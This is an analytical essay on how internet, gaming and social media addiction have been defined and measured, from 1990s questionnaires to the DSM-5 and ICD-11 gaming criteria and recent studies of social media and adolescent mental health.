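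Shotton's conclusions were mostly reassuring. She argued that computers did not turn sociable people into recluses, because those who became dependent would have been isolated anyway, and that dependent users differed little from other keen hobbyists. But her respondents had been "hooked" for at least five years, so she had to reconstruct what they had been like before, and she had only their own word that they were dependent. They overwhelmingly believed that computing had helped their intellectual development, job prospects and self-confidence. Their partners generally thought it had damaged relationships, so a questionnaire given only to users would have recorded mainly benefits.

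In the 1990s, British researchers surveyed schoolchildren about home video games, using adapted versions of the DSM's gambling criteria. John Charlton objected in 2002 that these surveys had probably measured preoccupation rather than addiction. He found that preoccupation, euphoria and tolerance (needing more play for the same effect) were also signs of high engagement, which can be healthy. A child could therefore show these signs without having a problem.

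### From a parody to a survey

In 1995 the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who had studied fruit machines, proposed the broader category of "technological addictions", which he defined as non-chemical addictions that involve interaction between human and machine. In April that year he asked in *Times Higher Education* whether the internet belonged among them. The New York Times had just reported on about 100 people who answered a journalist's query about overuse of online services. Of these, 22 described a cocaine-like rush and 12 said online chat relaxed them.

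Griffiths gathered more accounts from an academic discussion group. One man, whom he calls Gary, ran a campus computer lab where some students cried or grew angry when he made them leave after eight hours. Griffiths acknowledged that there was little evidence for "net addiction" and that it was unclear whether the addiction would be to the typing, the medium, the information, the role-playing games or the conversation. He also thought a machine's design mattered, including how fast it gave rewards and how it used light and sound. The questionnaires on internet use that followed dealt almost entirely with the user.

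Ivan Goldberg's satirical criteria for a harmful pattern of internet use were circulating by 16 March 1995. *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg* (Goldberg, 1995) required at least three of seven signs in the same 12 months. The signs included tolerance, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, and much time spent on related activities such as buying internet books or trying out new browsers. Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997) adds another of his symptoms, "voluntary or involuntary typing movements" when offline.

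Goldberg was making fun of the DSM's rigid language, but colleagues wrote back with serious confessions, and hundreds of self-described addicts surfaced after he set up an online support group. The confessions did not establish a disorder, and Goldberg remained unconvinced that there was one. Scientific American's *Internet Addiction* quotes him as saying in 1997 that such a group made "about as much sense as having a support group for coughers". He told the Daily Bruin (1998), a student newspaper, that the internet was about as addictive as work, and that workaholics were avoiding other problems in their lives.

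In his April article, Griffiths listed the signs that researchers should expect if the internet were addictive. Several match the signs in Goldberg's parody almost word for word, including the mentions of internet books and new browsers. The parody's wording was easy to use seriously because Goldberg had copied the form of a real diagnosis so closely.

Internet addiction started to appear in medical news when research on it had hardly begun. In February 1996 Viktor Brenner, a doctoral student, launched an online survey of internet use because, he said, "there is no real research on the phenomenon" (University at Buffalo, *New On-Line Survey*, 1996). Four months later the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* ran OReilly's article *Internet addiction* (1996), subtitled "a new disorder enters the medical lexicon". By 1997 Maressa Hecht Orzack was treating patients at a clinic in Massachusetts.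 According to Harvard Magazine, she and others had by then guessed, using alcoholism rates as a rough guide, that 4% of the 20 million Americans online, or 800,000 people, might be addicted.

Kimberly Young, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh at Bradford, developed the first widely used measure. She had published a case study of a 43-year-old homemaker, previously free of psychiatric problems, who took up chat rooms and within three months was spending up to 60 hours a week online. In August 1996 she presented a survey at the annual convention of the American Psychological Association. The survey used eight yes-or-no questions adapted from the DSM-IV gambling criteria. Young left out the criteria that depended on money, such as chasing losses, and reworded others to ask about preoccupation with the internet, a need for more time online, restlessness when cutting down, and lies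 to family members. She also asked whether people stayed online longer than they intended. Five or more "yes" answers classified a person as dependent, the same threshold as for the gambling diagnosis.

Young recruited participants through newspaper advertisements, flyers on college campuses and postings to online support groups for internet addiction, including the one Goldberg had started. People could also find the survey by searching the web for words such as "internet" and "addiction". She compared 396 dependents with 100 non-dependents. Dependents therefore made up 80% of the sample, but this figure cannot be used to estimate how common addiction was among internet users. People who already suspected a problem had far more reason to take part, and nobody knows how many others saw the advertisements and ignored them.

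The people who came forward for the survey averaged 38 hours a week online, and about 90% of their problematic use was two-way communication in chat rooms, multi-user games, newsgroups and email, according to Stanford University's *Pathological Internet Use*. The same page wrongly states that the American Psychological Association had recognised the disorder. Young had only spoken at the association's convention, and the association does not publish the DSM. Late in the decade, Psychiatric Times reported that nobody had yet done an epidemiological study of computer addiction.

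### The Internet Addiction Test

In 1998 Young published a longer questionnaire, the Internet Addiction Test, which became one of the most widely used scales in the field. Respondents answer 20 questions about how often, for example, they stay online longer than they intended or neglect household chores to spend more time online. Most researchers score each answer from 1 to 5 and add up the scores, for a total of 20 to 100. Others score from 0 to 5, so their totals run from 0 to 100.

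The same score can be classified differently from study to study. Suppose a student answers "sometimes" to all 20 questions, for a total of 60. In *Cross-lagged analysis of depression symptoms and internet addiction tendencies* (2026), any score of 50 or more indicates a tendency toward internet addiction. *Psychometric validation of Young's Internet Addiction Test among Chinese undergraduate students* (2025) uses four bands and classifies 60 as moderate addiction. *Internet Addiction and Its Associated Factors*, a review of studies of African students, gives the test's own bands, which would make the student a "possible problematic" user, but it counts everyone at 50 or above as addicted. *Characteristics and treatment response of self-identified problematic Internet users* sets the cut-off at 70 to avoid false positives, so it would not count the student at all.

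There has never been a sound threshold for these studies to apply. Young proposed three categories of user and years later replaced them with four. *Portuguese validation of the Internet Addiction Test* calls both sets of cut-offs speculative because no empirical or clinical study had established them.

The Portuguese researchers also found that the test was reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, and that its scores correlated at 0.82 with those on a standard depression questionnaire. They took the correlation as support for the test's validity. But a correlation of 0.82 means that the two sets of scores shared about 67% of their variation, which is a lot for measures of different constructs. The result comes from one sample, and it is also what one would expect if the test largely measured low mood or a general readiness to admit to problems.

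### Addicted to the internet, or to something on it?

A total score on Young's test does not show what the person was doing online. In 1999 Young divided internet addiction into five types: cybersex; online relationships; compulsive gambling, shopping or trading; information overload from endless browsing; and computer games. Griffiths replied that many of these people were not addicted to the internet. *Online addictions* (Griffiths, Pontes and Kuss, 2016) restates the argument that someone who gambles compulsively online has a gambling addiction, and the internet is just the place where it happens.

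Griffiths made an exception for people addicted to chat rooms or online role-playing, which they would not do anywhere else. He thought such cases were rare. In *Does Internet and Computer "Addiction" Exist?* (2000), he assessed five people who used computers excessively and judged only two of them addicted. Most of the five used the computer to make up for other problems in their lives.

Richard Davis proposed a compromise in 2001. *The evolution of internet addiction* (Griffiths, Kuss and colleagues, 2016) summarises his model of pathological internet use, which was the first to separate specific from generalized use. Specific use centres on one function, such as gambling or shopping, while generalized use takes in several aspects of a person's life online. In Davis's account, depression, social anxiety or another existing condition makes a person vulnerable, and the rewards of each new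 online activity reinforce the habit. Distorted thoughts, such as the belief that one is worth something only online, are the immediate cause of the symptoms.

In 2002 Scott Caplan turned the generalized half of this model into a questionnaire. It has subscales for the social benefits and better mood people find online, for compulsive use and withdrawal, and for negative consequences. Researchers can use the subscales to distinguish a person who goes online because conversation is easier there from one who can't stop, whereas Young's test combines all the answers into one total.

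The choice of construct affects how a clinician would treat a patient. In a hypothetical case, a shy man talks to strangers online every night and is failing his courses. By Young's criteria, he may be an addict who needs to control his use. Davis would look for the thoughts that make offline company seem hopeless to him. Other researchers, including Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, see heavy use as a way of compensating for something missing elsewhere, so they would treat his loneliness.

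*Is Internet Addiction a Real Thing?* (Konnikova, 2014) describes a college student, called Sue, whom the Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza treated. Sue was depressed, skipped classes, spent most of her time on social networks, and used the internet to arrange extreme sexual encounters with strangers. Her problem could have been the internet, her social life or her sex life. Potenza believed that for some patients constant connection was itself the attraction. He also thought that internet addiction remained disputed because internet use was changing too fast for researchers to keep up. In 2008 another psychiatrist, Jerald Block, had argued in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* that internet addiction belonged in the next DSM.

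### How the rule changes the count

Published prevalence estimates vary widely. According to Scientific American, researchers have used at least 18 different internet addiction tests, and estimates for the United States range from under 1% to over 8%. Norway's figure is 2% and England's is 18.3%, while estimates for adolescents in China and South Korea range from 2% to more than 35%. Comparing countries explains little of this variation, because the tests, cut-offs and kinds of people surveyed also differed from country to country.

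Holding the sample fixed and changing only the rule is more informative. Three studies, reported by Konnikova and by Griffiths and Pontes, allow this comparison. Each wider figure in the table is the sum of the two groups that the study reported.

| Sample | Wider rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 12,000 adolescents in 11 European countries | 17.9% with pathological or milder "maladaptive" internet use | 4.4% with pathological use |
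| Hungarian online gamers | 18.6% at medium or high risk of problematic gaming | 3.4% at high risk |
| Male students in Germany | 7.7% dependent on video games or at risk | 3.0% dependent |

A newspaper could accurately quote either column of the study. The wider rule gives a count 2.6 to 5.5 times as high as the stricter one, for the same people and the same behaviour.

### South Korea counts without waiting

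South Korea's government has run annual national surveys of internet addiction since 2004, nine years before the DSM mentioned gaming, and later extended them to smartphones. The surveys use questionnaires developed in Korea that sort people into a high-risk group, a milder risk group and everyone else.

*Clinical Characteristics of Diagnosis for Internet Gaming Disorder* (Jo, Bhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of the population at risk rose from 13.1% in 2013 to 21.8% in 2018. These totals are probably too high. The paper also gives 2018 rates of 18.1% for adults, 20.7% for children and 29.3% for adolescents, which would average 21.8% only if adolescents made up roughly a third of the population. The totals probably count the high-risk group twice. If so, the share at risk rose from 11.8% to 19.1%. The high-risk group grew from 1.3% to 2.7%.

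Even the corrected figures show a steep rise, with the share among children going from 12.4% to 20.7% in three years. An annual survey can detect such a change even if its cut-off is arbitrary, as long as the questions stay the same. But it cannot show whether the cause was more harm or just more smartphones, or how many of the people at risk are ill.

In their own study, Jo and colleagues enrolled children and adolescents in the Seoul area who had scored above the cut-off on at least one screening questionnaire for internet or smartphone addiction. Clinicians interviewed 188 of them, together with a parent or other caregiver. Of these, 73 (39%) met the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder, which the interviewers applied to internet and social media use as well as games, and 12 (6%) met the researchers' approximation of the ICD-11 criteria. The participants came from a clinical study,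 so these percentages don't apply to the national survey, but they show that many young people who score above a cut-off may not meet the criteria for a diagnosis.

Questionnaires can also miss people. Jo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which adolescents' own answers missed 44% of those whom clinicians diagnosed and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the others. Children may play down a habit their parents dislike.

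Griffiths, Kuss and colleagues suspect that culture inflates the Korean and Taiwanese figures. They think parents in the region tend to see anything that takes time away from family or study as a problem. That could explain part of the gap between countries, but not a rise within South Korea over five years, unless parents became much stricter in that time.

### Gaming enters the manuals

Before DSM-5 appeared in 2013, an expert group reviewed more than 250 articles, according to *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder*. The American Psychiatric Association left out internet addiction because it followed the view that people are addicted to activities, not to the internet itself. It listed internet gaming disorder only for further study, and one of the main reasons was that researchers had not used standard criteria. A 2013 review found 18 different screening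 instruments in 63 studies of problem gaming, with inconsistent symptoms and cut-offs.

Nancy Petry and Charles O'Brien, two members of the DSM-5 effort, wrote that before gaming disorder could become a full diagnosis, researchers would have to identify its defining features, show that the criteria were reliable and valid across cultures, measure its prevalence in representative samples around the world, and study its causes and biology. The 2022 text revision of the DSM-5 did not change gaming's status.

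WHO moved faster. From 2014 it held annual expert meetings in cities including Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul, with a total of 66 experts from 25 countries (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025, *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*). Gaming disorder was in the draft of ICD-11 by 2015 and in the version WHO released in June 2018. ICD-11 was adopted on 25 May 2019 and took effect in January 2022.

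The two manuals differ in what they count as symptoms and in how they combine them.

| DSM-5: internet gaming disorder | ICD-11: gaming disorder |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts to control play | Impaired control over gaming |
| Loss of interest in other hobbies | Gaming takes priority over other activities |
| Continued play despite known problems | Play continues or increases despite negative consequences |
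| Risk to, or loss of, a relationship, job or education | No separate criterion, but part of the impairment that a diagnosis requires |
| Preoccupation with games | None |
| Withdrawal symptoms | None |
| Tolerance | None |
| Deceiving others about time spent playing | None |
| Playing to escape a low mood | None |
| **Rule:** any five of the nine in 12 months, with significant distress or impairment | **Rule:** all three, normally for 12 months, with significant distress or impairment |

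Under DSM-5, 256 combinations of symptoms reach the threshold, compared with only one under ICD-11. Five of the nine DSM-5 criteria (preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape) have no counterpart in ICD-11, so a player could meet the DSM-5 threshold on these alone, without having lost control of playing. Preoccupation and escape are also common among enthusiastic players who have no disorder. The DSM-5 threshold is therefore easier to reach, although both manuals also require that the behaviour cause real distress or impairment.

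Conversely, a player who has lost control, given up other interests and kept playing despite the consequences meets all three ICD-11 criteria but may meet only three or four of those in DSM-5. ICD-11 also covers offline games, whereas the DSM-5 disorder concerns internet games.

*Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* (De Ternay, Simon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of criteria in an unusually representative sample. Almost all young Swiss men attend military conscription, and 2,620 men, 96% of those eligible at one French-speaking centre, agreed to take part. Of these, 3.83% had a probable gaming disorder by DSM-5 criteria and 2.48% by ICD-11 criteria. The cases are only probable because the men filled in a questionnaire and did not see a clinician.

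De Ternay and colleagues suggest that ICD-11 may identify fewer but more severe cases. Screening positive for depression was linked to gaming disorder under both sets of criteria, somewhat more strongly under ICD-11, while anxiety was linked to it only under DSM-5. But of the 95 men identified by the DSM-5 criteria and the 63 identified by ICD-11, only 30 were in both groups. More than half of the ICD-11 group did not meet the DSM-5 criteria, whereas nearly all of them should have if ICD-11 were just a stricter version of the same test. Some may have left DSM-5 questions unanswered, but the two questionnaires still seem to identify partly different people. In earlier research on patients seeking treatment, however, the two sets of criteria mostly coincided.

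In Jo and colleagues' Korean study, by contrast, all 12 young people who met the ICD-11 criteria also met the DSM-5 criteria. This result is less informative because the researchers built their ICD-11 measure from four of the DSM-5 items, so anyone who met it needed only one more symptom to qualify under DSM-5.

### The case for and against a gaming diagnosis

WHO's draft set off an argument well before its adoption. In an open paper first published in late 2016, Espen Aarseth and a large group of other scholars asked WHO to withdraw the proposal. They accepted that some players have serious problems, but argued that a diagnosis was premature, that researchers had relied too heavily on criteria for substance use and gambling, and that the diagnosis would stigmatize healthy players. Clinicians published a series of replies. Musetti and colleagues report that most clinically oriented psychiatrists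 and psychologists supported the diagnosis, while opposition came mainly from media psychology. The two groups may disagree partly because clinicians see the players who need help, while media psychologists mostly study those who do not.

On timing, the critics pointed to weak studies and the lack of an agreed way to assess the problem. Clinicians answered that patients were already asking for treatment and that a shared definition would improve care and research. In *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (2019), WHO's Vladimir Poznyak said that inclusion would "facilitate appropriate diagnosis and treatment". Later findings give the critics some support. Musetti and colleagues describe a study in which the overall rate of gaming disorder barely changed over a year, but 60.4% of the people diagnosed at the start had a different diagnosis by the end. Many of them had mild problems, which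 tend to come and go. Yearly surveys would have shown a stable prevalence and missed this turnover.

The objection to borrowed criteria applies more to DSM-5 than to ICD-11, which has no criteria for tolerance or withdrawal. But a review by Floros and Mylona, cited by Musetti and colleagues, found that ICD-11 defines gaming disorder and gambling disorder in essentially identical terms, without a clear justification. Gamblers can count the money they lose, but players mostly lose time, and how much time is too much depends on what else they would have done with it.

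It is also unclear whether gaming causes the trouble or accompanies it. Christopher Ferguson and colleagues analysed data on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that problem gaming was better understood as a consequence of other conditions, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Long-term studies cited by de Ternay and colleagues also suggest that depressive symptoms often come before gaming disorder, though each may contribute to the other. Supporters of the diagnosis point to brain studies in which people with gaming disorder resemble those with gambling and substance use disorders. These similarities are compatible with an addiction but do not show which problem came first.

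Critics concerned about stigma feared that parents and doctors would start treating an ordinary hobby as an illness. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* (2019) summarises the reply that a defined disorder need not affect most players and would help the few who are harmed. Jo and colleagues compare it to alcohol use disorder, which does not make every drinker an addict. ICD-11 also rules out a diagnosis based on frequent play alone. This reply is good for careful clinical interviews but weaker for questionnaires, which classify people by a cut-off score. In Jo and colleagues' study, 115 of the 188 young people who had screened positive met neither set of criteria for the disorder.

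The games industry went further than the academic critics. In 2019 the Entertainment Software Association, an American trade body, said that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive" and urged WHO to reverse course. The association had a commercial interest, and research had not proved its claim. Games companies hold detailed records of how people play, and some scholars have asked them to work with researchers to distinguish disordered from healthy play.

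### General internet use in 2026

ICD-11 put gambling and gaming in a new group, disorders due to addictive behaviours. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* lists the features they share: impaired control, precedence over other activities, and continuation despite harm. The group also has a residual category for other addictive behaviours. A clinician could use it for a patient who can't stop using the internet, but ICD-11 gives no criteria for this, so two clinicians might decide differently.

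Many researchers have therefore replaced "internet addiction" with "problematic internet use", a term that makes a weaker claim, but some still use the same tests. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) used the Croatian version of Young's test with adolescents and treated it as a general measure of problematic use because no major diagnostic system recognises internet addiction. The test's 20 questions are still those of 1998, when people mostly went online from a desktop computer.

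## Social media and young people's mental health

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004. Over the next 12 years, psychologists wrote several questionnaires for social media addiction, most of them adapted from the criteria for gambling, gaming or substance use. Public debate has mainly been about whether social media makes young people in general more anxious and depressed. That is a separate question from addiction, because a minority could lose control of their use while the average user is unharmed, and a platform could make most of its users slightly unhappier without addicting any of them.

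### From Facebook intensity to social media disorder

In 2007, Nicole Ellison, Charles Steinfield and Cliff Lampe published the first widely used scale, the Facebook Intensity Scale, after trying it on 286 undergraduates at Michigan State University. They treated Facebook as something that might be good for people. The scale combined each student's number of Facebook friends and daily minutes on the site with their responses to six statements, including one about being sorry if Facebook shut down. High scorers reported having more loose acquaintances who could pass on news or do favours, and students with low self-esteem seemed to benefit most. Researchers have since adapted the scale for chatbots.

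One of the earliest clinical reports came in 2010, when Greek psychiatrists described a 24-year-old woman who spent at least five hours a day on Facebook. She had lost her job as a waitress because she kept leaving work to check the site at an internet café.

The American Academy of Pediatrics gave a much broader warning in March 2011. A clinical report in its journal described "Facebook depression" as depression that develops when young people spend a great deal of time on social media and then show the classic symptoms. This wording implies that social media use causes the depression, which nobody had established. Two years later Lauren Jelenchick and colleagues tested the idea on 190 American university students. They asked the students at random moments over a week what they were doing online, and found no link between time on social networks and depression. This didn't settle the question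 either, because the sample was small and the students were older than the children the warning was about.

In 2012 Cecilie Schou Andreassen and colleagues at the University of Bergen published the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale. They wrote 18 items, three for each of the six components of addiction in the model described earlier (dominance, mood change, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse). They gave the items to 423 students and kept the best-performing one for each component. They suggested classifying a person as addicted if they answered "often" or "very often" to at least four of the six remaining items.

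Researchers adapted the scale to other platforms mostly by replacing the word "Facebook". Andreassen's group changed it to "social media" in 2016. *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)* describes how another team changed it to "Social Networks" in the 18 original items, then recruited 369 users through WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. Researchers in China did the same with a different Facebook scale, according to *Validation of the Social Networking Activity Intensity Scale*, and used a separate questionnaire to measure how intensively pupils used social networks. By changing the noun, researchers assume that a problem with Facebook in 2012 has the same symptoms as a problem with any later platform.

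The four-of-six rule also fits poorly with the usual definition of the condition. *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes* defines social media addiction as compulsive use that significantly disrupts a person's relationships, work, study or health. Only one of the six components, conflict, concerns such disruption. Someone who thinks about social media a lot, wants more of it, uses it to forget problems and gets restless without it has four symptoms and so meets the rule, even if they are doing well at school.

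Cut-offs differ as well. Scores on the social media version of the Bergen scale run from 6 to 30. Fanni Bányai and colleagues proposed a cut-off of 19 after analysing the answers of 5,961 Hungarian adolescents, 4.5% of whom fell into an at-risk group. In 2021 Tao Luo and colleagues compared Chinese adolescents' scores with psychiatrists' assessments and arrived at 24. Other scales have no cut-off. *Social network addiction symptoms and body dissatisfaction in young women* uses a 24-item questionnaire based on the criteria for substance addiction, and cites an earlier study that placed 11% of Spanish college students in a "high addiction" group. That study used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar answers. The method can show that one group scores higher than the others, but not that its members are ill.

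### The school survey

Regina van den Eijnden, Jeroen Lemmens and Patti Valkenburg published the Social Media Disorder Scale in 2016. They turned the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder into yes-or-no questions about social media and tested them on Dutch adolescents. They classified anyone who answered "yes" to at least five questions as a disordered user, the same threshold the DSM-5 uses.

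The scale soon reached far more people than most such questionnaires because the Health Behaviour in School-aged Children study adopted it. Research teams run this survey with WHO every four years. They set a higher threshold of six symptoms, which later work on a large Dutch sample supported. They call the result problematic use instead of a disorder. In the 2021–22 round, nearly 280,000 pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 took part in 44 countries and regions, mostly in Europe. The share who reached the threshold was 11% (13% of girls and 9% of boys), up from 7% in 2017–18.

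An increase of more than half in four years deserves attention, especially since the questions stayed the same. But the coronavirus pandemic fell between the two rounds and moved much of teenagers' social life online. The answers to some questions also depend on the family as much as on the child. Pupils report whether they have lied about their time on social media and whether they have quarrelled over it, and a child with strict parents has more reason to do both.

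The survey does help to separate heavy use from loss of control, which a count of hours alone could not do. Maartje Boer and colleagues analysed the 2017–18 answers of more than 150,000 adolescents in 29 countries. Problematic users reported lower wellbeing than other pupils in every country. Intense users, who were in contact with people online almost all day, reported lower wellbeing in countries where such use was unusual. In countries where it was common, they were, if anything, more satisfied with their lives.

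### Addicted to offline friends

The best-known attack on these scales is Satchell, Fido and colleagues' mock questionnaire, which classified 69% of respondents as addicted to their offline friends. Much of that figure came from a lenient scoring rule, but replacing social media with friends is also a way to test individual items. In an adapted version of the Bergen scale given in *Social Networking Site Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, respondents say how often they have become "restless or troubled" when prohibited from using social networking platforms. If the question were about being prohibited from seeing friends, most teenagers could truthfully say "very often", and a parent would worry more about one who did not. The same is true of spending a lot of time thinking about friends, or seeing them to forget personal problems.

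Two of the six items remain more plausible signs of a problem after the substitution. A person who has tried and failed to cut down on evenings out, or whose social life has damaged their job or studies, may well have a problem. The mock scale is therefore stronger evidence against the items about longing and preoccupation than against those about failing to cut down and harm to work or study. This distinction matters for social media because much of its use is contact with friends.

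The friendship scale passed the usual statistical tests, which undermines the argument, common in validation papers, that passing them shows a scale measures an addiction. The satire does not show that nobody loses control of social media use. It also does not show that high scorers on the real scales are healthy, since the researchers did not interview any of them clinically. To show that a high score means illness, researchers would have to compare scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as a clinical interview or school records. Luo and colleagues tried this, but their psychiatrists had no official criteria to apply.

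### Official recognition in 2026

As of December 2026, neither the ICD nor the DSM contains a diagnosis of social media addiction. A clinician can at most use the ICD-11's residual category for addictive behaviours, which has no criteria for social media.

Governments have recognised social media as a risk to young people's mental health, but they have not recognised a related disorder. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, said in an advisory that there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children and adolescents. Later that year a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. The two statements are compatible because Murthy asked whether social media had been shown to be safe, while the committee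 asked whether it had been shown to cause harm.

Legislators acted before researchers had settled whether social media harms young people's mental health. Australia's minimum age law, which took effect in December 2025, requires major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The law limits who can use the platforms but leaves their design largely unchanged for everyone else.

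### Does social media harm young people on average?

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski addressed this question in 2019 with data from three large surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Researchers who analyse such surveys have to make choices such as which questions represent wellbeing, which represent technology use, and which other factors to adjust for. One of the surveys allowed about 600 million combinations of these choices, called specifications, so an analyst could find a worrying or a reassuring result by picking the right one. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of specifications and looked at the whole range of results, a method called specification curve analysis.

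The typical association was negative but tiny. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. In the same data, regularly eating potatoes had a similarly small negative association with wellbeing, and being bullied had a much larger one. The potato comparison became famous, but it shows only that an association of this size can arise where a causal link is implausible. It does not show that technology has as small an effect as potatoes, since neither association measures an effect.

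Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected that the analysis had combined social media with television, games and general computer use, and girls with boys. When they repeated it for social media alone, they found larger associations, especially for girls. This is a fair criticism of applying the 0.4% figure to girls on Instagram, but the main limitation of both analyses remains that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more.

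Facebook's early growth offered a way around this problem, because the site opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. In a 2022 paper, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with about 430,000 responses to a national student health survey. Their method, difference in differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose average distress rises by 3 points at a college that has just got Facebook, and by 2 points over the same period at one still waiting for it. The first college would probably have seen a 2-point rise anyway, so the estimated effect is 1 point. The colleges can start at different levels of distress, provided that distress would have changed in parallel at both without Facebook.

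Facebook's arrival at colleges raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations, a unit based on how much students differ from one another. This was an estimated 22% or so of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that mental health problems had affected their academic work. The evidence suggested that comparing themselves unfavourably with other students was a cause. This is strong evidence that Facebook harmed these students, but they used it without smartphones, "like" buttons or recommended videos, so the size of the effect may not apply to 13-year-olds on TikTok.

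Deactivation experiments test what happens when people leave a social media platform. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited American Facebook users who agreed in advance on a price for deactivating their accounts for four weeks before the midterm elections. They then randomly assigned some to be paid to deactivate and the rest to carry on as usual. Deactivating freed about an hour a day on average and improved an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations.

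Allcott and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in a much larger experiment, run with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 presidential election and released as a working paper in 2025. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who stayed off for only the first week. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations overall and about 0.11 among women aged 18 to 24.

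Participants in these experiments knew they had quit, and some probably expected to feel better. They were also adult volunteers who took part during tense election campaigns, when a break from political news might have helped more than usual. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments in a 2024 review and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Critics replied that he had combined one-day breaks, which might cause something like withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks.

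In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues published an analysis of 11,876 American children who were followed for three years from age 9 or 10. Their average social media use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day. When children used social media more than was usual for them, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher than usual a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use the following year, which counts against unhappiness driving the use. The links were small, however, with standardised coefficients below 0.1. Another change in a child's life, such as a new school, could also have contributed to both the heavier use and the symptoms.

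A British study reported in January 2026 did not find this pattern. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. Heavier social media use did not predict more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later in girls or boys. Age may partly explain the difference. Nagata's participants used almost no social media at the start, so his study largely followed children who were taking it up, while many of the Manchester pupils were already regular users.

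Another American study suggests that hours of use may be the wrong thing to measure. In 2025 Yunyu Xiao and colleagues reported on 4,285 young people who had answered questions over several years about how compulsively they used social media, phones and games. Those whose social media use grew steadily more compulsive had about twice the risk of later suicidal behaviour as those whose compulsive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start did not predict that risk. The study cannot show that compulsive use caused the higher risk, since both could be signs of the same distress, but it is a reason to ask young people whether they can control their use as well as how much time they spend.

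### Why the studies can disagree

These researchers all asked about social media and mental health, but they did not compare the same things.

| Study | What differs or changes | Do friends' habits change too? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orben and Przybylski | Some teenagers use more technology than others | No | A single survey |
| Braghieri and colleagues | A whole college gets access to Facebook | Yes | Months to years |
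| Allcott and colleagues | One adult leaves | Mostly not | Four to six weeks |
| Nagata and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | A child uses more than usual | Possibly | One year |

The third column matters because social media is a network. A girl who deletes Instagram still has classmates who arrange parties there, so she may compare herself with others less but also miss time with friends. If the whole class deleted it, nobody would be left out. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this difference among American college students. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. Deactivation experiments can miss this kind of harm because participants leave while their peers stay.

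The numbers also conflict less than the headlines. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Commentators can agree on that result but disagree about whether it is trivial or, given how many people use these products, alarming. Small average shifts can also have larger effects at the extremes. If 100 in 1,000 students have symptoms severe enough to need help, and everyone's distress rises by 0.085 standard deviations, the number needing help will rise to about 116.

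Averages can also hide a badly affected minority. If 5% of users got worse by a full standard deviation, a serious decline, and the other 95% did not change, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, about what the deactivation experiments found. The average would be the same if every user got slightly worse. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know how effects vary from person to person, which neither a prevalence survey nor an average effect can show by itself.

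I think the evidence therefore shows a small average harm in some settings. The evidence on how large the harm is for the worst-affected children is much weaker.

### What Facebook and Meta knew

Facebook (now Meta) had data that outside researchers lacked. In 2019 its researchers Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis published a survey of 20,000 American users, matched with records of their activity on the site. They counted use as problematic if a person reported both a serious effect on sleep, relationships, work or school and either preoccupation or a lack of control. By this definition, at most 3.1% of American users had problematic use.

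Because the researchers had telemetry, they could also describe how problematic users behaved. These users spent more time on Facebook, particularly at night, and looked at more profiles relative to their news feeds. They responded to more notifications and were more likely to deactivate their accounts. Many were going through a major event such as a breakup. Outsiders can look for these specific patterns, which few academic surveys could have found. The patterns don't show whether Facebook caused the problem.

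A higher figure became public two years later. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal began reporting on thousands of internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. According to the newspaper, company researchers had estimated that about one in eight users, or some 360 million people, reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. That is four times the published rate. The two estimates used different definitions, and one covered the United States while the other was worldwide, so the gap does not prove the published study was dishonest. Facebook replied that problematic use was not the same as addiction.

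The most widely quoted document was a 2019 slide about Instagram that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image issues, and that most of these girls said Instagram had helped or made no difference. It added that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram had helped than said it had harmed them. Both the slide and Facebook's reply relied on teenagers' own opinions about Instagram's effect on them, and a girl cannot know how she would have felt without it. Still, Facebook's own staff had warned the company that some teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse.

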